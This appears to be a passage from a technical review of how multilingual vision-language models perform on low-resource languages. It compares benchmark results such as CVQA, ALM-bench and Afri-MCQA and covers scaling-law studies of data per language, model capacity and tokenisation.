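From the smallest model to the largest, the tier 1 image score rises by 42 points and the text score by only 5. The larger models are much better at using images in these languages, but only slightly better at understanding the sentences. InternVL's backbone and image encoder also change with size, so parameter count may not be the only cause. But the gap between the two scores also narrows in Qwen2-VL, which has a 675-million-parameter image encoder at every size. In the three languages, the gap falls from 29.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 72 billion, though Qwen2-VL's text score rises more than InternVL's,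 from 74.0% to 85.1%.

More training does not always close the gap so quickly. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in English exam questions with pictures of the same things, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points across 42 models. Among open models not specially trained to reason, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the gap by only 2.8 points. Reasoning models had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the rest. These comparisons mix model families with different training data and methods, which may matter more than size. The InternVL and Qwen2-VL comparisons avoid much of that variation.

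If size mainly improves the use of images, it should help less when a model can't understand the question. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Afri-MCQA*, a test of 15 African languages. The larger open models did little or no better than the smaller ones when the questions were in those languages. However, the models with image input came in only two sizes per family, such as 3 and 7 billion parameters. Tonja and colleagues also found large gaps between English and the African languages on separate text-only tests of inference and general knowledge. Because those tests used different questions from the image test, they are a looser control than the one in *MVL-SIB*.

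### What the control cannot separate

A model can also score low on images because it struggles with the task format. Centurio, which has about 8 billion parameters, scores 97.7% in English on sentences-to-topic with five sentences but only 35.6% on sentences-to-image. It can recognise the images. When shown one photograph and four topic words, it chose the right word at least 90% of the time for every topic. All the open models given this recognition test scored at least 83% on geography and at least 95% on the other six topics. Schmidt and colleagues attribute Centurio's low sentences-to-image score to training data that mostly put images before the text, whereas the task puts them after it.

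Sentences-to-image also requires a model to keep four photographs apart and match each to a letter. Doing this poorly lowers the image score in every language, and may lower it more when the model is already unsure what the sentences mean. The retained share could then fall even if the model linked images to Wolof words as well as to English ones. Testing this would require a version with only one photograph and a yes-or-no question about whether it fits the sentence.

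The text-only task is also fairly easy. To match a sentence to "sports", a model may only need to recognise a team's name. The tier 1 score of 80.9% therefore overstates how well InternVL understands those languages, and language may account for more of the drop on questions that depend on every word. The backbones may also have seen the sentences, which come from a public translation dataset, during text pre-training. Schmidt and colleagues warn that this would inflate the scores.

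The word that replaces each photograph is always in English, so the control removes the image without adding any text in the low-resource language. In an ordinary conversation, someone without a photograph would have to describe what it would show in their own language.

### Replacing images with text in the same language

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-ASIA*, made that kind of comparison with questions about eight Asian countries. Native speakers wrote questions about images, then reworded each one so it could be answered without the image. Both versions were available in English and the local language.

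Seven models answered the questions about Mongolia in both English and Mongolian, in text and image versions. For six of them, the advantage of text over images was smaller in Mongolian than in English. GPT-4o scored 59.8% with text and 53.0% with images in English, but 43.2% and 41.4% in Mongolian. Some open models scored too low in Mongolian for their gaps to mean much, but GPT-4o did not. On the Singapore questions in Tamil, GPT-4o scored higher with images (62.4%) than with text (53.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar advantage with images. This is probably because a model shown a picture of a dish doesn't have to understand a description of it in Tamil.

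Images also helped in *ORBIT* (Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues, 2026), which tested small VLMs on judging whether written evidence and an image supported a claim. The researchers machine-translated the claims and evidence into eight languages, including Welsh, Māori and Tigrinya. Without images, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 54.3% in English and an average of 36.2% on six language pairs that each included a low-resource language. Guessing would give 33%. Adding the images raised the average for those pairs to 41.7%.

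Trieu and colleagues blamed the drop on both poor understanding of the text and a weak link to images. Their text-only test supports the first explanation, since most of the drop remained without images, but it doesn't show that the link to images gets weaker. Poor translations may also have contributed, although they found that translation quality alone could not explain the pattern.

*MInfoVisQA* (2026) reverses the control by keeping the question in English and translating the text inside the image. All 25 models, including current ones, did worse than when the text in the image was in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 1.5 points, GPT-6 Astra lost 4.2, and the open model Qwen3.5-397B lost 13.0. Some of these losses may come from how the translated text was rendered rather than from the language.

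## ALM-bench, CVQA and later tests: language difficulty or missing cultural knowledge

Suppose someone photographs a *jebena*, the clay pot in which Ethiopians brew coffee, and asks a VLM in Amharic what people use it for. A wrong answer could come from poor comprehension of Amharic or from missing information about the pot. Training on more Amharic text would help with the first problem, but the second requires pictures and facts about Ethiopia, which could come with text in any language. *MVL-SIB* avoids this ambiguity by using the same images for every language, so it can't measure how well models answer questions about the places where people speak those languages.

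### Asking the same question in two languages

The most direct way to separate language difficulty from missing cultural knowledge is to ask about the same image in both the local language and English. If a model can identify a jebena (an Ethiopian coffee pot) when asked in English but not in Amharic, it has the cultural knowledge, so the Amharic must be the obstacle. If it fails in both languages, it probably lacks the knowledge, though it may have misread the photograph or the question may be hard.

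English is an imperfect control. A translator who renders "jebena" as "coffee pot" reveals the answer. The local language can also help a model recall facts about a place, since people write about their own food and festivals mostly in their own language. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a test of reasoning about long videos, kept each video fixed and translated the questions into the test's five other languages. Accuracy was usually highest in the video's own language. The gap between English and the local language is therefore the difficulty of the language minus any such advantage, so it can understate that difficulty.

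### CVQA

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 questions in 31 languages about images from 30 countries. Fluent speakers of each language who knew the local culture wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and translated them into English by hand. The topics include food, landmarks, animals and public figures. The writers used their own photographs where they could, because models may have seen images from the web during training.

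| Model | English (%) | Local language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 |
| CLIP | 42.7 | 30.6 |
| mBLIP (BLOOMZ) | 39.3 | 32.7 |
| Multilingual CLIP | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| mBLIP (mT0) | 31.3 | 30.9 |

These are all old models now. Guessing gives 25%, so LLaVA lost more than half of its above-chance performance when the questions were in local languages. GPT-4o lost almost nothing on average, but it got about a quarter of the questions wrong whether they were in English or a local language, so the language of the question was a much smaller problem for it than whatever made the questions hard in English. The mT0 version of mBLIP also had almost no gap, but only because it did so badly in English.

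LLaVA's results by topic also point to a language problem. It lost 19 points on objects and 18 on plants and animals, but only 8 on pop culture and 9 on geography. Answers about pop culture and geography are often names, which can look much the same in two languages, while the words for objects, plants and animals usually look different.

Romero and colleagues warn that scores may not be comparable between countries, because some teams wrote simple questions about what an object is and others wrote questions that needed deeper knowledge. Comparing the two languages within one country's questions is safer. Even the English scores may overstate the models' ability. LLaVA's English accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30% when the researchers left the four options out of the prompt and counted the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer.

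### Results by country

*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) later reported CVQA scores in English and the local language for each country, including scores for Pangea-7B, an open VLM built for 39 languages. The last column of the table, calculated from these scores, gives the share of Pangea-7B's above-chance English performance that it kept in the local language.

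| Questions about | English (%) | Local language (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 72.9 | 72.9 | 1.00 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 1.12 |
| Kenya (Swahili) | 77.2 | 64.1 | 0.75 |
| Mongolia (Mongolian) | 52.9 | 42.0 | 0.61 |
| France (Breton) | 45.2 | 34.3 | 0.46 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 60.7 | 35.9 | 0.31 |
| Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 70.6 | 39.1 | 0.31 |

Pangea did nearly as well on Sri Lanka as on Brazil when the questions were in English. It evidently had a good deal of knowledge about Sri Lanka, so its low score in Sinhala comes mainly from difficulty with the language. The same is true of Amharic. On Japan, by contrast, it scored low in English and slightly higher in Japanese, so either the model lacked knowledge or the questions were hard. Its Breton score seems to reflect both difficulty with the language and missing knowledge.

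CVQA has four sets of questions about Indonesia, each in English and a different local language. Pangea scored between 56% and 60% on all four sets in English, but 62.1% in Indonesian, 53.0% in Sundanese, 49.2% in Javanese and 47.4% in Minangkabau. The questions differ between the sets, but the similar English scores suggest that they were about equally hard. If so, most of the difference in local-language scores must come from the languages.

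### ALM-bench

*All Languages Matter* (Vayani, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALM-bench, which has 22,700 questions in 100 languages. The questions cover 19 domains, some general and some specific to a culture, and native speakers spent over 800 hours checking the material. Tonja and colleagues point out that the benchmark still relies heavily on images from the web and questions written by a language model.

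GPT-4o scored 78.8% overall on ALM-bench, with 88.4% in English and 50.8% in Amharic, according to *Cultural inclusivity in AI*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the benchmark. The best open model, GLM-4V-9B, scored 51.8% overall. Even the best models had trouble with low-resource languages, particularly African and South Asian ones.

GPT-4o's drop of nearly 38 points in Amharic could come from difficulty with the language or from missing cultural knowledge, because the cultural questions in Amharic are about different things from those in English.

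### Training on cultural data

If missing knowledge is the problem, teaching a model more about each culture should help. Nyandwi and colleagues tried this with Pangea-7B. They selected people, places and objects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found images of them on Wikimedia Commons. They turned the facts about them into questions using templates in 39 languages, had language models make the wording more natural, and used VLMs to discard images that didn't match. This produced 22 million questions.

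They trained Pangea's connector and language backbone on 13 million of these, plus 5 million multiple-choice questions made from the same sources, and left the image encoder unchanged. They also mixed in 5.8 million examples from Pangea's original training to preserve its earlier abilities. They called the resulting model CulturalPangea.

| Test | Pangea-7B (%) | CulturalPangea (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
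| ALM-bench, English | 71.5 | 75.9 | +4.4 |
| ALM-bench, 38 other languages | 59.9 | 63.5 | +3.6 |
| ALM-bench, Amharic | 25.7 | 31.3 | +5.6 |
| ALM-bench, Sinhala | 21.0 | 36.2 | +15.2 |
| CVQA, all countries, in English | 64.9 | 66.2 | +1.3 |
| CVQA, all countries, in local languages | 57.5 | 59.1 | +1.6 |
| CVQA, Ethiopia, in English | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| CVQA, Ethiopia, in Amharic | 35.9 | 39.7 | +3.8 |
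| CVQA, Sri Lanka, in English | 70.6 | 69.8 | −0.8 |
| CVQA, Sri Lanka, in Sinhala | 39.1 | 39.1 | 0.0 |

The training clearly raised ALM-bench scores, but the overall gap with English grew slightly, from 11.6 to 12.4 points. The scores also don't show that the model improved because it learned about culture. The new questions were in 39 languages, including Amharic, so the model also got more practice in reading and writing those languages. It practised multiple-choice and true-or-false questions too, and ALM-bench has both. The researchers compared CulturalPangea with the original Pangea. To isolate the effect of the cultural content, they would have needed to compare it with a version of Pangea that had the same amount of extra training in the same languages on ordinary images.

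The CVQA scores are more informative because the model also improved on Ethiopian questions in English. Better Amharic can't explain that, so the model may well have learned something about Ethiopia. But it still scored 23.5 points lower in Amharic than in English, compared with 24.8 before. CVQA averages about 266 questions per country and language, so the gains in English and Amharic amount to only six to ten questions each. Some of the gain could also come from images that appear in both CVQA and the training data, since both include pictures from Wikimedia Commons.

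The oddest result is for Sinhala, where the model gained 15 points on ALM-bench but none on CVQA, possibly because some ALM-bench questions require a written answer, while CVQA is multiple choice. Training on millions of question-and-answer pairs may have taught the model to write acceptable answers in Sinhala without making it much better at understanding the questions.

CulturalPangea also improved by an average of 3.3 points on ALM-bench in 17 languages that were not in the new data. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that knowledge learned in one language carried over to others. The largest gain was in Scots Gaelic, from 28.3% to 39.4%. Irish, a close relative, was in the data and gained 9 points, so some knowledge of the language itself could also have carried over.

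In their CVQA tables, the English and local-language scores of Llama 3.2 11B and Molmo-7B have probably been swapped. Llama 3.2 11B is listed at 68.4% on Ethiopian questions in Amharic but 41.9% in English, and Molmo-7B shows the same implausible pattern. Comparisons between these two models and CulturalPangea on CVQA are therefore unreliable.

### African languages

*Afri-MCQA*, by Tonja and colleagues, uses the same design as CVQA, with about 500 questions in each of its 15 languages. Native speakers wrote every question in both their own language and English. The last column is again calculated from the published averages.

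| Model | English (%) | African languages (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 43.6 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 43.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5 | 40.5 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 0.23 |

As on CVQA, the open models did much worse in the local languages than in English, while the best closed model scored only a little lower on average. Gemini did slightly better in Amharic (78.2%) than in English (76.1%).

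The gap between open and closed models is even wider without multiple-choice options. With GPT-4o-mini judging the answers, Gemini got about 38% right in both English and the African languages. Gemma 3 12B got 19% in English and 7% in the African languages.

Gemini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 65.4% in Sesotho, which its average does not show. But the Sesotho and Zulu results are erratic. The prompts behind these scores named the country each question was about. When the researchers left the country out, Gemini's accuracy on the South African questions rose from 67.4% to 88.8% in English but fell from 61.9% to 40.0% in Zulu. There is no obvious reason why naming South Africa would make English questions so much harder, so a fault in how the program read the answers seems more likely. The results for these two languages are therefore poor evidence either way.

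Tonja and colleagues also ran text-only tests that require no knowledge of Africa. On the inference test, where guessing would give 33%, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B scored 81.1% in English and 34.3% in the African languages. A model this weak in a language will fail on questions about images in that language even if it has the cultural knowledge to answer them.

They concluded that language is the main limitation, because models lost 13 to 47 points on the text tests but only 2 to 19 on the image test. The conclusion is probably right for the open models, but that comparison doesn't support it. The loss on the image test also comes from changing the language, and it is smaller partly because the models scored lower on that test in English. After correcting for guessing, Qwen 7B lost 75% of its English performance on the image test and 77% on a text test of general knowledge.

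Missing cultural knowledge can be seen in the English scores instead. In English, Gemini scored 94% on general knowledge and 78.7% on the African images, while Gemma 3n 4B scored 62.2% and 55.2%. The comparison is rough, but Gemini's drop of about 15 points is much larger than the 2.4 points it lost when the language changed.

Web search can also test for missing knowledge, because it gives a model facts without improving its understanding of the language. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains difficult text-only questions about everyday situations in 51 regions, written in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.9% on its own and 44.5% with web search, so some of its errors probably came from not knowing the relevant facts. Most of the errors remained with search, however, and many of the questions also required several steps of reasoning.

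### Larger models in the same family

When Tonja and colleagues asked their questions in African languages, Gemma 3 27B scored only 0.2 points higher than the 12B version. Gemma 3n 4B led the 2B version by one point, but the two are level if Chichewa is excluded. The 4B model's Chichewa score of 53.18% is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the model's Kinyarwanda score and far above any other open model's score in Chichewa.

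The larger Gemma 3 and Qwen models were no better than the smaller ones in English either, so these results are weaker evidence about low-resource languages than they appear to be. The test didn't measure whatever the extra parameters improve.

Larger models seem to do better on some kinds of cultural knowledge. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tested models on Bengali culture. With questions in English, accuracy rose from 43% for Gemma 3 4B to 62% for the 12B version on history, and from 41% to 57% on national achievements. On food and general culture, the larger model was slightly worse. The smaller model may already have learned about common dishes and customs, while historical facts are rarer in training data and may need more parameters to store.

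### Questions that need no cultural knowledge

Language alone can cause a large drop in accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on science and mathematics questions with images, in English and six Indian languages. These questions are the same everywhere, so a lower score in Bengali than in English can't come from missing knowledge of Bengal. The open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 20 to 22 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. Gemma 3 27B had the smallest drop, at 9.8 points, and GPT-4o had the highest average in the Indian languages, at 43.2%.

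All eight models lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages of southern India than in the Indo-Aryan languages of the north. The difference was largest, at 13.2 points, for Aya Vision 8B, whose developers list Hindi among its languages but no Dravidian language. That fits an explanation based on training data.

Not all of the drop reflects poor understanding. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL 7B to think step by step, with the instruction written in the language of the question, its accuracy hardly changed in English but fell by 14.4 points in Bengali and 11.4 in Kannada. In those two languages, the scoring program also failed more often to find an answer in the model's output.

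Here Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 4.3 points higher than the 7B version in the low-resource Indian languages and 1.0 point lower in English. The gap between English and the Indian languages therefore narrowed by about 5 points, from around 20 points to around 15.

In languages with more data, a little extra training can remove most of the gap. In *PAMUK-BENCH*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,200 English image descriptions into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian, keeping the images the same. They tested models on five tasks, including writing captions and finding images. The models did much worse outside English at first, but training them on each task closed nearly all of the gap. None of these languages is among the lowest-resource, so the models had probably seen plenty of text in all of them. The same training might help much less with a language that a model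 can barely process.

*MultiInpaintCOCO*, which also uses the same images for every language, found small differences between languages for the strongest models it tested. For one of them, MEXMA-SigLIP 2, the margins of error in all 13 other languages overlapped with those in English. For a Qwen 3 model, only Azerbaijani, Czech and Slovak were clearly worse than English.

### Models released in 2026

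*MInfoVisQA* tested models from 2026 on text-heavy images such as charts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall accuracy, at 81.9%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 79.9% and the open model Kimi K3 at 79.2%. When the text in the image, the question and the answer were all in the same language, Gemini and Kimi both averaged about 80.4% across languages. But the gap between the best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 points for Kimi. In Telugu, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

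The questions were translations of the same originals, so cultural knowledge can't explain Kimi's wider spread. But the models had to read Telugu in both the image and the question, and the scores don't show which was harder for Kimi. Telugu has far more written material than most of the world's languages, so a model that handles it well may still fail in Wolof or N'Koo.

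## Text-only training experiments: how data per language and model capacity set performance

Small text-only models take so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them and control the amount of text in each language, instead of inferring it from published models. The results are relevant to VLMs because a VLM's language backbone learns most of a language from text alone, and because the text-only control in *MVL-SIB* suggests that poor understanding of the language causes much of the drop in accuracy on low-resource languages.

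Most of these experiments measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −average of log p(next token | preceding tokens)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the loss. Researchers can compute both for any language with some text held out from training, so they are useful for languages without a benchmark.

In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) tested mBERT, a text model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with data ranging from 15.5 gigabytes for English to 10 megabytes for Yoruba. At finding names in text, mBERT matched or beat an older method in most languages, but its scores fell sharply in the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias. In the very smallest, it scored over 10 points below the older method. Single-language versions for Latvian, Afrikaans,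 Mongolian and Yoruba did even worse than mBERT, so sharing a model with a hundred other languages did not cause the poor performance in these four.

The correlation with Wikipedia size was harder to interpret because the labelled examples for the task also came from Wikipedia. Languages with little pre-training text therefore had few labelled examples too. Once Wu and Dredze accounted for the number of examples, a larger Wikipedia no longer predicted a higher score.

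### Ten thousand small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, avoided this problem by controlling how much text each model was trained on. They trained 1,989 single-language models covering 252 languages, in three sizes from 4.6 to 29.5 million parameters. Each model was trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. All 252 languages had enough text for 1 million tokens, but only 28 had enough for 1 billion.

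For each language and model size, a fitted curve predicts a single-language model's performance from the amount of text it was trained on. The curve can also convert any other model's performance into an equivalent amount of data. For example, a multilingual model might have seen 1 million tokens of Yoruba but predict Yoruba as well as a single-language model would with 1.2 million. Training on the other languages would then have helped as much as 200,000 more tokens of Yoruba, or 20% more data. The estimates are rougher for languages with only one or two data points, whose curves had to take part of their shape from other languages.

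They then trained 8,454 multilingual models, each on one target language plus ten others chosen to be either similar or dissimilar to it. The ten added languages contributed up to 1 billion tokens in total. The target language kept all of its own text and its own tokeniser, so its scores were comparable with those of the single-language models. The extra vocabulary brought the largest models to about 46 million parameters.

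| Text in target language | Added text | Model size | Equivalent change in target-language text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Similar languages, best case | 46 million | +33% |
| 1 million tokens | Dissimilar languages, best case | 46 million | +22% |
| 1 million tokens | Similar languages, best case | 9 million | +12% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 46 million | −63% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 9 million | −88% |

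The 33% gain came from adding 100 million tokens of related languages, so about 300 of these tokens helped as much as one token in the language itself. Adding 1 billion tokens gave a smaller gain of about 22%. Similar grammar mattered most, explaining 24.2% of the variation in performance. Adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this to only 26.4%.

For languages with 10 million tokens of their own, adding 1 billion tokens hurt performance in the two smaller model sizes but not in the largest. For languages with 100 million or more, it hurt performance in every model size.

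This is the curse of multilinguality. When the total amount of training text is fixed, adding languages leaves less text for each, so scores would fall even in a model with unlimited capacity. Chang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by keeping the amount of text in the target language constant. They concluded that the added text was using up the model's limited capacity, and the smaller losses in larger models support this. But they always added ten languages, so they varied the amount of added text but not the number of languages.

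The curse of multilinguality mostly did not affect low-resource languages because model capacity was not limiting their performance. With 1 million tokens, the single-language models performed about equally well at all three sizes, so extra parameters were of little use without more text.

A 7-billion-parameter backbone has about 150 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. Chang and colleagues expected a model with enough capacity for dozens of high-resource languages to be impractically large, but that now looks too pessimistic.

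### A scaling law with the number of languages in it

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the curse, they trained models on between 4 and 50 languages, with an equal share of text for each, and fitted this formula to the loss in a given language:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens in that language, and K is the number of languages. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last is the loss due to limited data.

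φ and ψ determine how the size and data terms change as languages are added. The fitted φ is 0.11, so the size term grows, which is the curse of multilinguality. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so the data term shrinks, because training on one language improves performance on others.

From these values, Longpre and colleagues calculated how much the model and its training data must grow to add languages without raising the loss in any of them. Four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 12 languages at 10 billion tokens each, would need 2.8 billion parameters and about 6.9 billion tokens per language to cover 48 languages. The computation needed rises about 3.8-fold, mostly because there is more text to train on, and the curse of multilinguality accounts only for the 1.4-fold increase in parameters.

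Many languages don't have 6.9 billion tokens. MADLAD-400, the web text collection behind *ATLAS*, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili. The model would have to go through the Swahili text about nine times to reach 6.9 billion, and this formula treats repeated text as if it were new. A separate *ATLAS* formula counts the first pass in full and each later pass for less, so repetition eventually stops helping.

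### What would help Swahili more: parameters or text?

Longpre and colleagues also published fits for models trained on a single language. For Swahili, the formula is:

L = e^4.13 / N^0.26 + e^5.51 / D^0.26

Take a model with 800 million parameters that has read all 770 million tokens once:

- Size term: e^4.13 / (8 × 10⁸)^0.26 = 0.30
- Data term: e^5.51 / (7.7 × 10⁸)^0.26 = 1.21

The predicted loss is 1.51, and four-fifths of it comes from the shortage of text. Ten times as many parameters would lower the loss to 1.37, while ten times as much text would lower it to 0.97, a reduction about four times as large.

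For English, by contrast, the size term is larger than the data term. With the English fit, the same model trained on all 2.8 trillion tokens has a size term of about 0.11 and a data term of about 0.03, so a larger model would help more than additional English text.

The Swahili figures are rough because the available text began to repeat after only a few measurements, and nobody could test the prediction for 7.7 billion tokens on this collection. But the contrast with English is large, and it fits the text-only results in *MVL-SIB*, where larger InternVL models understood low-resource sentences only slightly better than smaller ones.

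### How far other languages can replace missing text

In the *ATLAS* example, each language needed 32% less text after the number of languages quadrupled, so transfer made each token worth about 1.5 tokens. The best case in Chang and colleagues' experiment was 1.33, which is in the same range despite the different methods and very different model sizes. English has about 3,600 times as much text as Swahili in MADLAD-400, so transfer on this scale closes very little of the gap.

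Some languages help more than others. Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on two languages in equal parts and counted how many tokens each needed to match a single-language model:

transfer score = (2 × single-language tokens − bilingual tokens) / single-language tokens

Half of the bilingual model's text is in the other language, so a score of zero means that the other language neither helped nor hurt, and a negative score means that it hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese scored higher, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. However, fewer than a hundred of the 1,444 scores in the full table come from bilingual training runs, and the rest are predictions from experiments that used less compute.

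The scores also depend on the stage of training. Longpre and colleagues compared models after 42 billion tokens, by which point a well-resourced language has less to gain from a partner language. They found that transfer looked better in larger models and earlier in training, which is the relevant stage for a language with under a billion tokens.

Their comparison also found that continuing to train an existing multilingual model on one language worked better than starting from scratch until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A model would need about 190 passes through the Swahili text to reach even 144 billion tokens.

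*ATLAS* covers more languages than most similar studies. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), another scaling law, predicts a language's loss from the combined transfer it receives from all the other languages. It fits well for English, French, German and Korean, but none of these is a low-resource language.

### The curse in newer models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which store several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and use only one or a few of them for each token. They can therefore hold many more parameters without much more computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 models with 1 to 32 experts on 1 to 200 languages. Each model used between 93 and 590 million parameters per token.

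One experiment compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, after both had trained on the same amount of text in each of the original 12. In ordinary models with a single expert, the extra languages raised the average loss by 0.080. With 32 experts, the increase was 0.014, or 83% less. Repeat runs at one model size gave reductions of 66% to 84%. This is good evidence for the capacity explanation, since the experts add capacity and change little else. The benefit was less consistent on benchmarks. On two tests of choosing how a passage continues, the experts helped less with 200 languages than with 12.

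An average can also hide worse results in individual languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, using 1.92 times the computation returned the average loss for the original 50 to its earlier level, but 32 of them still did worse than before. A version with 2.32 times the computation brought all of them back to their earlier level.

Some researchers doubt that the number of training languages matters much. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion in English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. English loss stayed at 2.678 when each language's share followed the amount of text available, but rose from 2.675 to 2.707 when languages with little text got a larger share.

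They describe this as no significant curse, and the rise is small. But the total amount of non-English text never changed. With natural shares, the rarest of the 400 languages contribute hardly any text, so they can't take up much of the model's capacity. The result is compatible with that of Chang and colleagues, where the amount of added text caused the harm. Stable English scores also don't show whether performance in the other languages improved or declined.

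Adding languages may not inherently make a model worse. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, so going from 100 to 200 languages would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 20. But the proof covers only how the representations are arranged, and a model also has to store the words and grammar of each language. In practice, trained models did get worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on the data, the computation and the evaluation method.

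The curse is weaker still in the later stage, when developers train a pre-trained language model on specific tasks. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on mathematics and on calling software tools. Adding languages to the training data generally helped or made no difference, and low-resource languages gained the most. The only clear decline was a slight one on tool calling, in a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

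### Tokenisation

The amount of text in a token varies between languages, so equal token counts can represent different amounts of training text. If a tokeniser needs 2.5 tokens of a language for each token of the English translation (a token premium of 2.5), 770 million tokens of that language contain only as much text as 308 million tokens of English. The model therefore trains on fewer words for the same number of tokens, and has to piece more of them together from fragments that mean little on their own.

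For *ATLAS*, Longpre and colleagues trained some Swahili models with a Swahili-only vocabulary and others with a vocabulary shared by hundreds of languages. Their fits predict that the shared vocabulary raises the loss of the 800-million-parameter model above from 1.51 to 1.65, which would cancel out the gain from ten times as many parameters.

Language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, than in fusional languages, such as Spanish, even with the same number of training tokens. Agglutinative languages build long words from many parts, each with its own meaning, while fusional languages pack several meanings into one ending. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, looked at tokenisation and data size as possible explanations for this gap.

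Tokenisers that cut words in the wrong places did not seem to be the reason. In a test of 22 languages, the tokenisers split words at the tested boundary in 66% of cases for agglutinative languages and 53% for fusional ones. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens had no clear relationship with perplexity. However, each tokeniser served a single language. Differences between languages can be far larger when many languages share a tokeniser, so this result doesn't rule out tokenisation as a cause in VLMs.

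Arnett and Bergen then examined how researchers measure dataset size. Computers store an unaccented Latin letter in one byte but a Khmer character in three, and some languages need up to five times as many bytes as English for the same content, a ratio called the byte premium. Among models whose training text had been scaled up to compensate, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that unequal amounts of data explain the gap and that neither type is inherently harder to learn.

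That conclusion is too strong, because an 11-point difference that narrowly misses significance is weak evidence that no difference exists. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) also point out in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that the scaled models differed from the earlier ones in vocabulary size, training data and languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. They object to comparing perplexity between languages at all, because each model predicts a different text, split into tokens differently. A cleaner test would train two models per language that differ only in whether the data are scaled.

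Poelman and colleagues suggest another reason why some languages may be harder to model. Within words, many more different tokens can follow a Finnish token than an English one, and their probabilities are more even, so the next token should be harder to guess. They have not yet tested whether this predicts how well models perform.

Tokenisation seems to cause at most part of the curse of multilinguality. Pixel language models read text as images, without a text tokeniser. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports that their scores still fell on all five benchmarks as languages were added, even though the amount of data per language stayed the same. Using a larger model more than made up for the loss.

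For the lowest-resource languages, tokenisation is probably a secondary cause of poor performance. A byte premium of 5 means that a dataset holds a fifth as much text as its size in bytes suggests. This matters a lot when two languages have similar amounts of data, but it is small compared with the 3,600-fold difference in data between English and Swahili.

### Better text or more text?

Researchers can separate the effects of data quality and quantity by changing the training text while keeping the number of tokens fixed. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, did this in *ÜberWeb* (2026). It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages, and tested them on knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension.

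Improving only the English half raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, with gains in every language except Bengali. Improving both halves raised them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so 16.9% would take a score of 40 to about 47. The starting point was public web text that others had already filtered, and unfiltered text might have left more room for improvement.

The company's bilingual experiments show that better text can improve performance considerably without extra parameters. The company also argues that the curse of multilinguality comes largely from poor data rather than limited capacity, but these experiments can't establish that because they never vary the number of languages.

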